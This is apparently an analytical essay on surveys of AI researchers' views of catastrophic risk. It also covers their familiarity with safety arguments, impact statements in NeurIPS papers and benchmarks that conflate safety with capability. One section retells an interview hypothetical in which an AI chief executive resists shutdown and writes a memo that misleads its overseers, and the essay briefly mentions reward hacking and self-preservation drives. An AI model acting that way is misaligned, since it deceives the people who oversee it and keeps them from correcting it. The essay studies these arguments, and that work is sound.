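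O'Donovan and colleagues objected more broadly that by asking researchers for a probability, AI Impacts treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. Being able to train an image classifier does not give a researcher special knowledge of the fate of humanity, but this matters less if one uses the survey to learn about the researchers instead of the future. Grace defends the survey partly on the grounds that it contradicts the old claim that nobody working in AI was worried, which it can do even if all the forecasts are worthless.

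They also noted that the series comes from an organisation that focuses on existential risk, and other critics have suspected that the surveyors want to please their funders. AI Impacts replies that it has little need to please anybody because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of the money goes on paying people to take part. Grace finds it odd to suppose that her team would spend 100,000 dollars on reducing bias if doing so obliged them to introduce bias. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of deliberate slanting, but it doesn't address the choice of subject. People who worry about extinction will naturally fund and write surveys that ask about it. The UCL team, who think the public debate overstates such risks, chose a question that let respondents leave them out. Both choices are legitimate, but each made certain headlines more likely.

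### The people who did not answer

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not respond. If those who find AI alarming were more likely to respond, the results exaggerate how worried researchers are. This would be an example of non-response bias, which a larger sample does not correct. The usual margin of sampling error on 51% of 1,489 people is about 2.5 percentage points either way, but it assumes that those people are a random sample of everyone invited.

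Suppose instead that we assume nothing about the silent. About 759 people gave a probability of at least 10%, and 18,385 of the people invited gave no answer that Grace's team could count. Perhaps none of those 18,385 would have said 10% or more, or perhaps all of them would. The share $s$ among everybody invited could therefore lie anywhere in the range

$$\frac{759}{19{,}874}\;\le\; s\;\le\;\frac{759+18{,}385}{19{,}874},$$

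which is about 4% to 96%. (Some of the 19,874 were outside the target group. If mistaken invitations were as common among the silent as among those who replied, the range becomes 5% to 95%.) The UCL survey is no better off. The 3.4% who named existential risk are about 126 people out of 99,516 invited, so the true share could lie anywhere from 0.1% to 96%.

Nobody believes the extremes. It is more useful to work out how lopsided the response would have to be. If people who would say 10% or more were $k$ times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be

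$$s=\frac{0.51}{0.51+0.49\,k}.$$

The estimate is 34% with $k=2$ and 26% with $k=3$. It would fall to 10% only if worried researchers were more than nine times as likely to answer as others. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 round, one commenter did a similar calculation and thought even a factor of three was implausibly large, because the invitation described the survey as being about "progress in AI" and gave worried people no obvious extra reason to answer.

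AI Impacts describes several checks, nearly all on the 2023 round, when 15% of the people invited took part. The invitation did not mention risk, and the team paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. Around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Few people can therefore have quit because they objected to the questions about extinction.

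The team also found that women were about two-thirds as likely as average to take part, and that they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But women were only about a tenth of the researchers invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to answer, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for this would make the field look slightly more worried.

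The most convincing check is how much respondents had already thought about the subject. Only 10.3% of the AI Impacts respondents called the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many can have been safety researchers. Among those who had thought about it only a little or very little, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people who had chosen to attend a Harvard discussion of the subject gave a median of around 50% before it started. They were a different population and answered a slightly different question, but their much higher median gives some idea of how a group brought together by interest in AI risk would differ from the AI Impacts respondents.

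These checks make a massive bias unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one. Researchers who think speculating about the future is a waste of time may ignore an invitation to a survey on the future of AI, and they are probably less worried than average. In 2024 the team invited people who declined the survey to explain why. Only a dozen did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. The response rate was also lower in 2024, so the checks from 2023 may not fully apply to that survey. The share of all researchers who would say 10% or more could plausibly be a third instead of a half, but it is very unlikely to be a few per cent.

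The same check makes the survey weaker evidence that researchers have considered the risk. If people who have barely thought about a subject give the same typical number as everyone else, that number probably doesn't rest on much study of the arguments. Measuring how well researchers know those arguments would require a different kind of survey.

The UCL team reported no comparable checks, although they acknowledged that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Counting only the surveys they analysed, as AI Impacts prefers, gives about 4%.

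### More safety research, but no agreement on speed

Researchers agree much more about safety research than about probabilities. In the 2016 round, 47% wanted the field to give it higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a separate survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, found 68%. In the later AI Impacts rounds, the share was about 70% in 2023, according to DailyAI, and 72% in 2024.

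Most of the change therefore came before 2021, well ahead of the public alarm of 2023. Some of it may reflect a difference in wording, since Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, which hardly anyone opposes. The near-standstill since then may also hide some movement. Respondents compared the priority they wanted with the priority at the time, and safety research has grown, so someone who said "more" in both 2021 and 2024 was asking for more on top of a larger amount. However, saying "more" did not require anybody to give up a grant or delay a paper.

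Researchers are split on how fast AI should advance. Grace's team asked them which rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents were to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which ruled out the objection that slowing down would only hand the lead to a rival. Portfolio reported that 34% of respondents in 2024 chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

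In a survey where about half of researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, a third would like AI to advance faster, even without a race. Some people must hold both views, or something close to both. They may expect large benefits, or think that slowing down would not make AI any safer. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar combination. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). Two-thirds of all respondents in that study agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects in the world. This is evidence against the idea that researchers see the consequences as someone else's responsibility, though agreeing with such a statement is as easy as asking for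 more safety research.

Grace's figures were nearly two years old when she published them, and much has happened in AI since. A newer poll is much weaker. The online publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. Of these, 30.4% thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. However, 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29.1% expected it to be bad. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently about the same poll, reported that more than half wanted to slow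 or stop that development.

Researchers may have become more worried since 2024, but a poll this small can't establish a rise from a third to a half. With 103 people, sampling error alone is about 10 percentage points either way, and the questions were different. The poll also counted people who had only contributed to papers, including papers without peer review. It came a few weeks after a burst of publicity about AI risk, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's future.

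### Who is missing

The surveys cover academics best. At least three-quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The UCL team offered the survey only in English, and only 8% of those who named a country worked in China. AI Impacts finds people to survey through their publications, and the frontier developers have published less and less at the venues it uses. Grace's team therefore think the survey probably underrepresents these companies' researchers, as Portfolio noted. These researchers' opinions matter most to the charge.

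Evidence of what applied researchers think is limited and conflicting. AI Impacts found that in 2023 researchers in industry, like other respondents, gave a median probability of at least 5% to human extinction or disempowerment. But in the UCL survey, researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Some company staff are far more alarmed than the typical survey respondent. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Coxon claimed that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by 2030. However, Hubinger works on alignment and Coxon was explaining why he had resigned, so neither can represent the many engineers who train the models and say nothing in public.

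Product engineers are probably even harder to reach, because they may never publish a paper, and both AI Impacts and the UCL team found their respondents through papers.

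## Do researchers know the arguments about advanced AI?

A researcher's estimate of the probability of disaster is weak evidence of what they have read or understood. Severin Field tested knowledge more directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Most had little or no familiarity with the term for a standard argument that advanced AI might resist being switched off. Field concluded that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. There is reasonably good evidence that this gap in knowledge exists, but much weaker evidence that it explains the scepticism.

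### Four terms from each field

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% answered. Most people on the list had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Field added around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and some safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the study.

Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from safety research and four from mainstream machine learning, on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Each list ran from widely known terms to highly specialised ones. Besides the alignment problem, the safety terms were:

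- scalable oversight, which here means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than the people checking them;
- instrumental convergence, the specialists' term for Russell's point that systems with very different goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on;
- coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

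The table gives the share of people who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 0% | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 26% | 43% |
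| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |

Field's abstract says that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, which contradicts the table. According to the results section, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. The abstract is therefore wrong, since at least 37% had heard of the term.

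The machine-learning half of the table also shows that familiarity with a term is a poor measure of familiarity with the idea behind it. Empirical risk minimisation is the textbook name for minimising a model's average error on its training examples. Anyone who has trained a model in the usual way has done this, yet 43% of respondents barely knew the name. More of them were unfamiliar with it than with the alignment problem.

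### Nine beliefs

Field also asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements, based on common objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns give average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
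|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
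| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger gets too much publicity and still want engineers to attend to it.

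The columns for safety researchers and industry are based on very few people. Field reports that 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers and 16.3% worked in industry. Those percentages match 8 and 14 people out of 86, presumably because the other respondents stopped before the question about their job. All nine averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people, most of them from the same fellowship.

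Field sees two world views in the answers. People who regard AI as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn the machines off. They also want AGI sooner. People who regard AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect AIs to have self-preservation drives and to think researchers should be concerned.

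Field derived the two labels from correlations between answers, not by sorting respondents into two groups. The threshold for linking two beliefs was a correlation of 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents probably held some beliefs from each set.

### What researchers said when they heard the arguments

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, presented the arguments to researchers and asked what they thought. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates spoke to 97 people in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. The invitations offered payment and did not mention AI safety. Few people replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly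 people. Of those interviewed, 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% of AI alignment. These figures predate ChatGPT and would probably be higher now.

Gates illustrated both arguments with an imaginary AI chief executive. In the first, its owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. The argument is that such wishes are hard to express mathematically, so a highly intelligent system will fail to optimise exactly what its designers intended, which is dangerous. The second argument describes instrumental convergence, though it does not use the term. The AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, and because it needs human approval, it writes a memo that leaves out inconvenient information.

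For each argument, 55 of the 97 researchers said at some point that it was valid. Many were probably working out their opinions as they spoke, since at least 18 called the alignment argument valid at one point in the conversation and invalid at another. Objectors to this argument said that:

- developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work;
- testing would catch failures before release;
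- designers would choose a better objective;
- perfect alignment was unnecessary;
- people have alignment problems too.

Researchers most often replied to the second argument that nobody would design the AI's objective in that way, or that people or other AIs would oversee it. The first reply seems to miss the point, because the argument is that ordinary objectives create the incentive without anyone designing it. Oversight is a better reply, although the AI in Gates's example succeeds by misleading its overseers. Another 17 people said misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment.

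In July 2022 Gates wrote to 86 participants, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% had done anything new at work because of it. Gates did not ask whether they had become more or less worried. Those who had not accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect more often (about 60%) than those who had (45%). None of the 13 people who had expressed interest in working on long-term safety later reported doing anything new.

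### Does unfamiliarity explain the lack of concern?

Field found that people who knew the safety terms were more concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others. Only about 23 people were in the familiar group, so chance could easily explain the second gap, though probably not the first.

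The handful of safety researchers could account for much of the pattern. They know the terms and they are worried, so including them creates a correlation even if the two are unrelated among everyone else. If safety researchers make up a share $p$ of the sample, and familiarity and belief are unrelated within each group, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta_x\,\Delta_y}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y},$$

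where $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_y$ are the gaps between safety researchers and others in average familiarity and average agreement, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations across the sample. For the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, Field's table implies a $\Delta_y$ of about −1.75 and gives a $\sigma_y$ of 1.19. Suppose that $p$ is 0.08, that safety researchers rate their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than others do, and that $\sigma_x$ is 1.3. The formula then gives about −0.17, most of the −0.23 that Field reported. The assumptions about familiarity are guesses, but Field could check the result by leaving the safety researchers out.

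Even a sound correlation would not show that knowledge causes concern, because people who already worry about AI may read more about its risks. Field's fellows presumably had some interest in AI risk before they joined a safety fellowship.

Field ran one experiment that could separate cause from effect. Respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random: an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents liked Russell's text best. Their concern rose slightly after reading, but not enough to establish an effect, and results were similar across the four texts. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, got past this stage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The reading also took less than five minutes,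 too little time to become familiar with a subject.

Gates's interviews provide a better test, because everyone heard the arguments. Of the roughly 57 people who had not already heard of AI alignment, 30 (53%) accepted the alignment argument, compared with about 25 of the 40 or so who had (about 62%). That gap is well within chance. Once Gates had explained the argument, already knowing the term made little difference, and nearly half of the newcomers remained unconvinced.

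Longer exposure to the arguments does not necessarily produce agreement either. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to examine why they disagreed. According to the institute's summary, the concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither side changed its view much after extensive exposure to the other's arguments. This shows that people can know the arguments well and still reject them, but the result may not apply to AI researchers, because most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

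Researchers' use of safety vocabulary may also reflect who they associate with. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that can do AI research, and so perhaps improve itself in the way Good imagined. Twenty named this as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. This is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the team had recruited partly through papers on self-improving AI and through personal contacts.

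All of Field and colleagues' participants who worked at frontier developers described regular internal discussions of self-improving AI, and one said the company's leaders brought up the worries themselves. Academics, by contrast, had often given the subject little thought. One doctoral student said raising it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants also said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, so the companies may attract people who are already concerned as well as make their staff concerned. Outsiders cannot always learn the arguments by reading. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with safety specialists, began from the observation that many of their ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations.

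Better studies could separate these explanations. An experimenter could invite a random sample of conference authors to a paid course lasting several hours, without revealing the subject in advance. Half would study the best arguments for and against loss of control, and half would study something unrelated. If knowledge causes concern, the first half should be more worried several months later. To learn whether concern makes people read, one could survey the same researchers every year and see whether their concern or knowledge tends to rise first. To test the effect of community, one could compare people who explain the arguments equally well but differ in whether they know the jargon. If those who know the jargon are more worried, their extra concern probably comes from belonging to the community that uses it.

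### Knowing the hazards without the vocabulary

Sceptics can reply that a researcher may understand how a system fails without knowing safety specialists' name for the failure. Someone who has watched a game-playing program collect points by exploiting a bug understands reward hacking well enough. Applied researchers also do some safety work under other names, such as robustness. In Field's survey, 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, although 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. So at least 14% of respondents held a belief much like the one the term describes but barely knew the term.

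Some researchers also avoid the subject for reasons they have thought through. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven later regretted taking part in an AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Some of Gates's interviewees similarly wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems before working on it.

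Sceptics could reverse Field's argument and say that safety researchers may worry because they don't understand the technology, since those in the sample knew somewhat less machine learning than the others, especially specialised topics such as Markov random fields. This inference would be as weak as Field's, and it depends on the same handful of people. Gates's interviews also give some evidence against it, since the interviewees who accepted the arguments had noticeably higher h-indices, a measure of how many well-cited papers a researcher has written.

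The sceptics' reply is stronger for hazards that researchers meet in their own work than for loss of control, because a researcher who trains image classifiers will never see one try to avoid being switched off. Some of the evidence on this point does not depend on jargon. Gates described the chief executive and its misleading memo in plain words, and researchers still commonly answered that nobody would design such an objective. Field's statement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI is equally plain, and about a third of respondents agreed with it.

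## Do research papers deal with the risks?

Survey answers depend partly on the questions asked, whereas researchers largely decide for themselves what to put in their papers. Before 2020, influential machine-learning papers almost never mentioned that the work could do harm. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined the 100 most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML. Ninety-eight of them did not mention any potential harm.

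Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper. They noted every quality the paper presented as a merit, and rated its treatment of negative potential on a four-step scale, from no mention to a discussion that deepened the reader's understanding. Two people coded 40% of the papers, and they agreed well about negative potential (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One paper mentioned a possible harm in passing, and another discussed one in mostly abstract terms. The papers also said little about the good their work might do. 68% mentioned no need in society, and only 4% argued carefully that the work served one. Performance was the most commonly claimed merit, appearing in 96% of papers.

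Birhane and colleagues chose papers for their influence, so the sample can't represent the average paper. But the papers that didn't discuss harms included ones on face-swapping, video synthesis and identifying people in images. A researcher who proves a theorem about how fast an algorithm runs can reasonably think there is no harm to discuss, but that is much harder to believe of one who has built a better way to swap faces.

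### When a conference made authors write about impact

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, including possible good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and the organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of it. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply. In 2021 new organisers replaced the requirement with a checklist that asked authors, among other things, whether they had discussed potential negative impacts. They encouraged this discussion but did not require it. They also strengthened the conference's ethics review, which could now lead to rejection on ethical grounds alone.

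This change is a rough natural experiment, because it shows what authors at the same conference did with and without an obligation. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted in 2020. They assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and read the 361 shorter statements by hand. They classified 185 papers (10%) as opting out, some with just the words "Not applicable". Another reader might have put the share between 7% and 11%, since 74 of the short statements were ambiguous.

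Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, wrote software to search 2021 papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact". They found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. To check for discussions the software had missed, they read 12 of the other 1,566 papers and found none. A sample that small is statistically compatible with the software having missed discussions in up to about 22% of the 1,566. Even then, the true share would be about 48%, far below the previous year's 90%.

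Most authors wrote about impact when it was required, and only a minority did when it was optional. But the page rules also changed in 2021, when any discussion of impact in the main paper began to count towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page, but authors could use it for other material.

### What authors wrote

It is hard to say how many authors named a harm. Ashurst and colleagues found at least one synonym for "negative" in 80% of the 2020 statements and one for "positive" in 90%. Synonyms for "limitation" appeared in 37% and synonyms for "strength" in 60%. They acknowledged that this measure is crude. An author could warn that a method would help the secret police without using any word on the list. Their counts of individual words give firmer limits. The word "safety" occurred 202 times in 1,898 statements, so at most 11% of the statements contained it. At most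 6% contained "malicious" and at most 4% contained "surveillance".

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 of the 2020 statements. They drew their categories from the text instead of fixing them in advance, and stopped at 300 because further statements were adding little. The table gives their 11 types of impact. The shares add up to more than 100% because an author could mention several types.

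| Type of impact | Share of statements | A typical point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | Faster methods save time, money or energy |
| Bias and fairness | 24% | Genetic risk scores are more accurate for people of European ancestry |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% | Self-driving cars need systems that withstand disturbances |
| Privacy | 19% | Cheaper devices could make surveillance worse |
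| Generalisability | 15% | The method could work on more kinds of problem |
| Accuracy | 13% | Users could solve practical problems more accurately |
| Interpretability | 10% | People could find faults in a model more easily |
| Environment | 10% | Running the method uses a lot of energy, or saves it |
| Work | 6% | Automated calls could replace community health workers |
| Media | 6% | Image tools could help people spread false news |
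| Wider access | 6% | Amateurs could use machine learning |

These figures include both benefits and harms. The most common impact was efficiency, which authors mostly presented as a benefit. Loss of control is not one of the 11 types, so it can't have been a common theme, though some authors may have mentioned it. Few respondents to the UCL survey's open question about worries mentioned it either.

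Some authors were very specific. One team discussed what their method would mean for parole decisions. Others just named a field in which someone might use the work, or said that the consequences depended on the application. Authors commonly described the benefits at length and added a brief caveat at the end. One team ended by conceding that their reinforcement learning method, like any other, might have military uses. (Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results.) In 64% of the statements, authors identified who might be affected, though often only by naming a field such as healthcare. In 10%, they indicated when the effects might occur, but seldom more exactly than "immediate" or "long-term".

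### Whom authors held responsible

Few authors tried to prevent the harms they described. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 24% of the 2020 sample indicated who should act, such as the companies deploying a system, policymakers or other researchers. Another 7% recommended precautions without saying who should take them. In a random sample of 231 of the 2021 statements, Liu and colleagues found that 14% attributed possible harm to malicious users and 18% to people applying the work in settings it wasn't suited to. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and only 2.2%, or five papers, put one into practice. In one of the five, researchers concerned about the environmental impact of training transformers, a type of large neural network, offered a way to do the calculations with less computing. This reduces harm, but researchers publish improvements of this kind regardless of environmental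 concerns.

Liu and colleagues describe three ways authors passed on responsibility for risks. Some told practitioners to take care. Some argued that their whole subfield had the same problem, as in a paper on clustering (sorting data into groups) whose authors expected it to add no harms beyond those already known. Others left the matter to future work. Company engineers pass on responsibility in similar ways.

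Telling practitioners to take care is sometimes reasonable, because the inventor of a general-purpose algorithm can't know which hospital will use it or on which patients, while the hospital's engineers can. But those engineers need to know how the method fails, and the inventor is best placed to tell them. Liu's team found that authors who appealed for caution usually gave little further guidance.

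Ethics reviewers got authors to do more. Liu and colleagues read 96 public reviews of 50 papers from 2021. In 51% of the reviews, reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 27% they asked them to take steps to reduce the harm. They asked for additional material in 67% and for removals in 6%. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and accepted at least some of the suggestions in every reply. One team agreed to stop using a collection of 80 million small images that its creators had withdrawn.

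That is good evidence that outside pressure can change the research itself, not only the paragraph about it. But it probably overstates how cooperative authors are, because they were replying to people who could affect whether the conference accepted their paper, and the reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public. Reviewers could also be lenient. One defended a paper that used two large, ethically questionable image collections, arguing that the collections were reasonably well established and that a single team should not have to answer for them.

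### Why authors say so little

An author who doesn't mention harm may have neglected it, run out of space, or judged correctly that the method carries little risk. The 2020 statements help somewhat to tell these apart.

Lack of space explains very little of what happened that year, because authors could write as much as they liked. They wrote an average of 169 words, about seven sentences, and half wrote 138 words or fewer. Lack of space is a better excuse for the papers that Birhane and colleagues studied, although there was still room for a sentence on the dangers of face-swapping.

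Ashurst and colleagues found that 25% of authors in theory and 24% in optimisation opted out of discussing their work's impact, compared with 2% of those working on applications. This is roughly what one would expect if authors were judging sensibly whether they had anything to declare, but it isn't the whole explanation, because theorists disagreed about what their work implied. In a sample of 300 statements, Nanayakkara and colleagues found 27 in which theorists argued that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences, and 30 in which they described indirect or potential ones. One group of theorists, for example, thought their results could help people design tools to protect against leaks of private information. Computer-vision researchers also wrote less than those working on language (166 words against 223, leaving out one exceptionally long statement), although vision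 is the technology behind facial surveillance.

Many authors also seem to have put little effort into their statements. Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey by Abuhamad and Rheault in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. A paper at such a conference typically takes months of work. But the organisers gave authors little guidance and no reward for writing a good statement. They also announced the rule when much of the research was already too far along for the exercise to change it. Some authors who supported the requirement found the thinking to be the most valuable part.

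Published statements can also make researchers look less careful than they are. A researcher who foresees a serious harm at the start may choose a different project and never write a paper about the first one. That researcher would not be counted among the 2.2% who put a precaution into practice.

A long statement does not prove restraint either. The longest in 2020, at 4,337 words, appeared in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a large language model that preceded ChatGPT. The statement covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some researchers joined the paper mainly to do this analysis. On this evidence, a frontier developer considered the risks of its system more fully than almost any academic at the conference, and it then built more powerful systems.

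### How many papers are about safety?

Some researchers make risk the subject of their work instead of adding a paragraph about it. Even Birhane and colleagues' sample includes work on making image classifiers resist deliberately misleading inputs. That is research on a way AI fails, whether or not it discusses the harm its own method could do.

The share of AI research that concerns safety depends heavily on what counts as safety. At NeurIPS 2020, for example, authors put 4% of papers under "social aspects of machine learning", the subject heading closest to risk, but 21% of the 300 sampled statements mentioned robustness or reliability. Neither figure is a count of safety papers, though either could arguably serve as a rough substitute.

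Researchers' familiarity with safety varies in the same way. Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety broadly in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and found that only 3% of researchers were not familiar with it at all. But a third of Field's respondents had either never heard of the AI alignment problem or only heard of it.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a broad definition of AI safety. They object to the idea that it is mainly about existential risk, partly because this puts off researchers who care about safety but doubt the predictions of extinction. To find out what safety researchers work on, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed papers in November 2023. They looked for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and followed citations from 11 influential papers, which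 gave them 2,783 papers in total. They kept the 383 that were mainly about AI, gave a clear need for safe AI as a motive, and were not too specific to one application.

Counting matching words alone would therefore have given a count of safety papers about seven times as high. Some of the excluded papers may have been good safety research on a single application, so the smaller number may be too low.

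Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for instance how to train a classifier when some labels are wrong. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including whether a system would accept correction, systems that tamper with their own reward, and existential risk. Loss of control, the critics' central worry, falls largely within this group, although some work on misaligned goals appears under "lack of control enforcement".

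This review is good evidence that many researchers in ordinary machine learning work on ways their systems can fail and give safety as a reason. It can't show that safety work makes up a large part of the field, because the search left out papers without safety words. Including "robust" in the search terms also made it likely that robustness would feature heavily in the results. However, the review underrepresents work on advanced AI, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mostly left out preprints, company reports and online forums, where researchers publish much of that work.

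The review is also relevant to the claim that AI lacks a safety theory, since it found few proofs about systems' behaviour even within safety research. Only about 10% of the 383 papers presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without testing them in practice. Most of the other papers that proposed algorithms tested them by experiment, often without any rigorous guarantee.

### Does a better safety score mean a safer model?

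Another problem with a broad definition is that some of what researchers call safety may just be making models more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether the models that do best on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are simply the most capable ones.

They first measured how capable each model was in general. They took a set of chat models and their scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had the same average and spread. If $B_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, the model's capability score is

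$$c_i=\sum_j B_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The weights $v_j$ come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. They used Spearman's correlation, which for $m$ models without ties is

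$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If five models came out in the same order except that two neighbours swapped places, the correlation would be $1-12/120$, or 90%.

MT-Bench is one of their examples. It has 80 conversational questions, and a language model grades the answers by criteria meant to match people's preferences. Researchers have used such tests to measure alignment, reasoning that an aligned assistant gives people what they want. MT-Bench scores had a 78.7% correlation with general capability, higher than the average correlation of 67.5% among the capability benchmarks. They also had a 79.8% correlation with the amount of computing used to train the models, so a developer could expect a better "alignment" score just by training a larger model.

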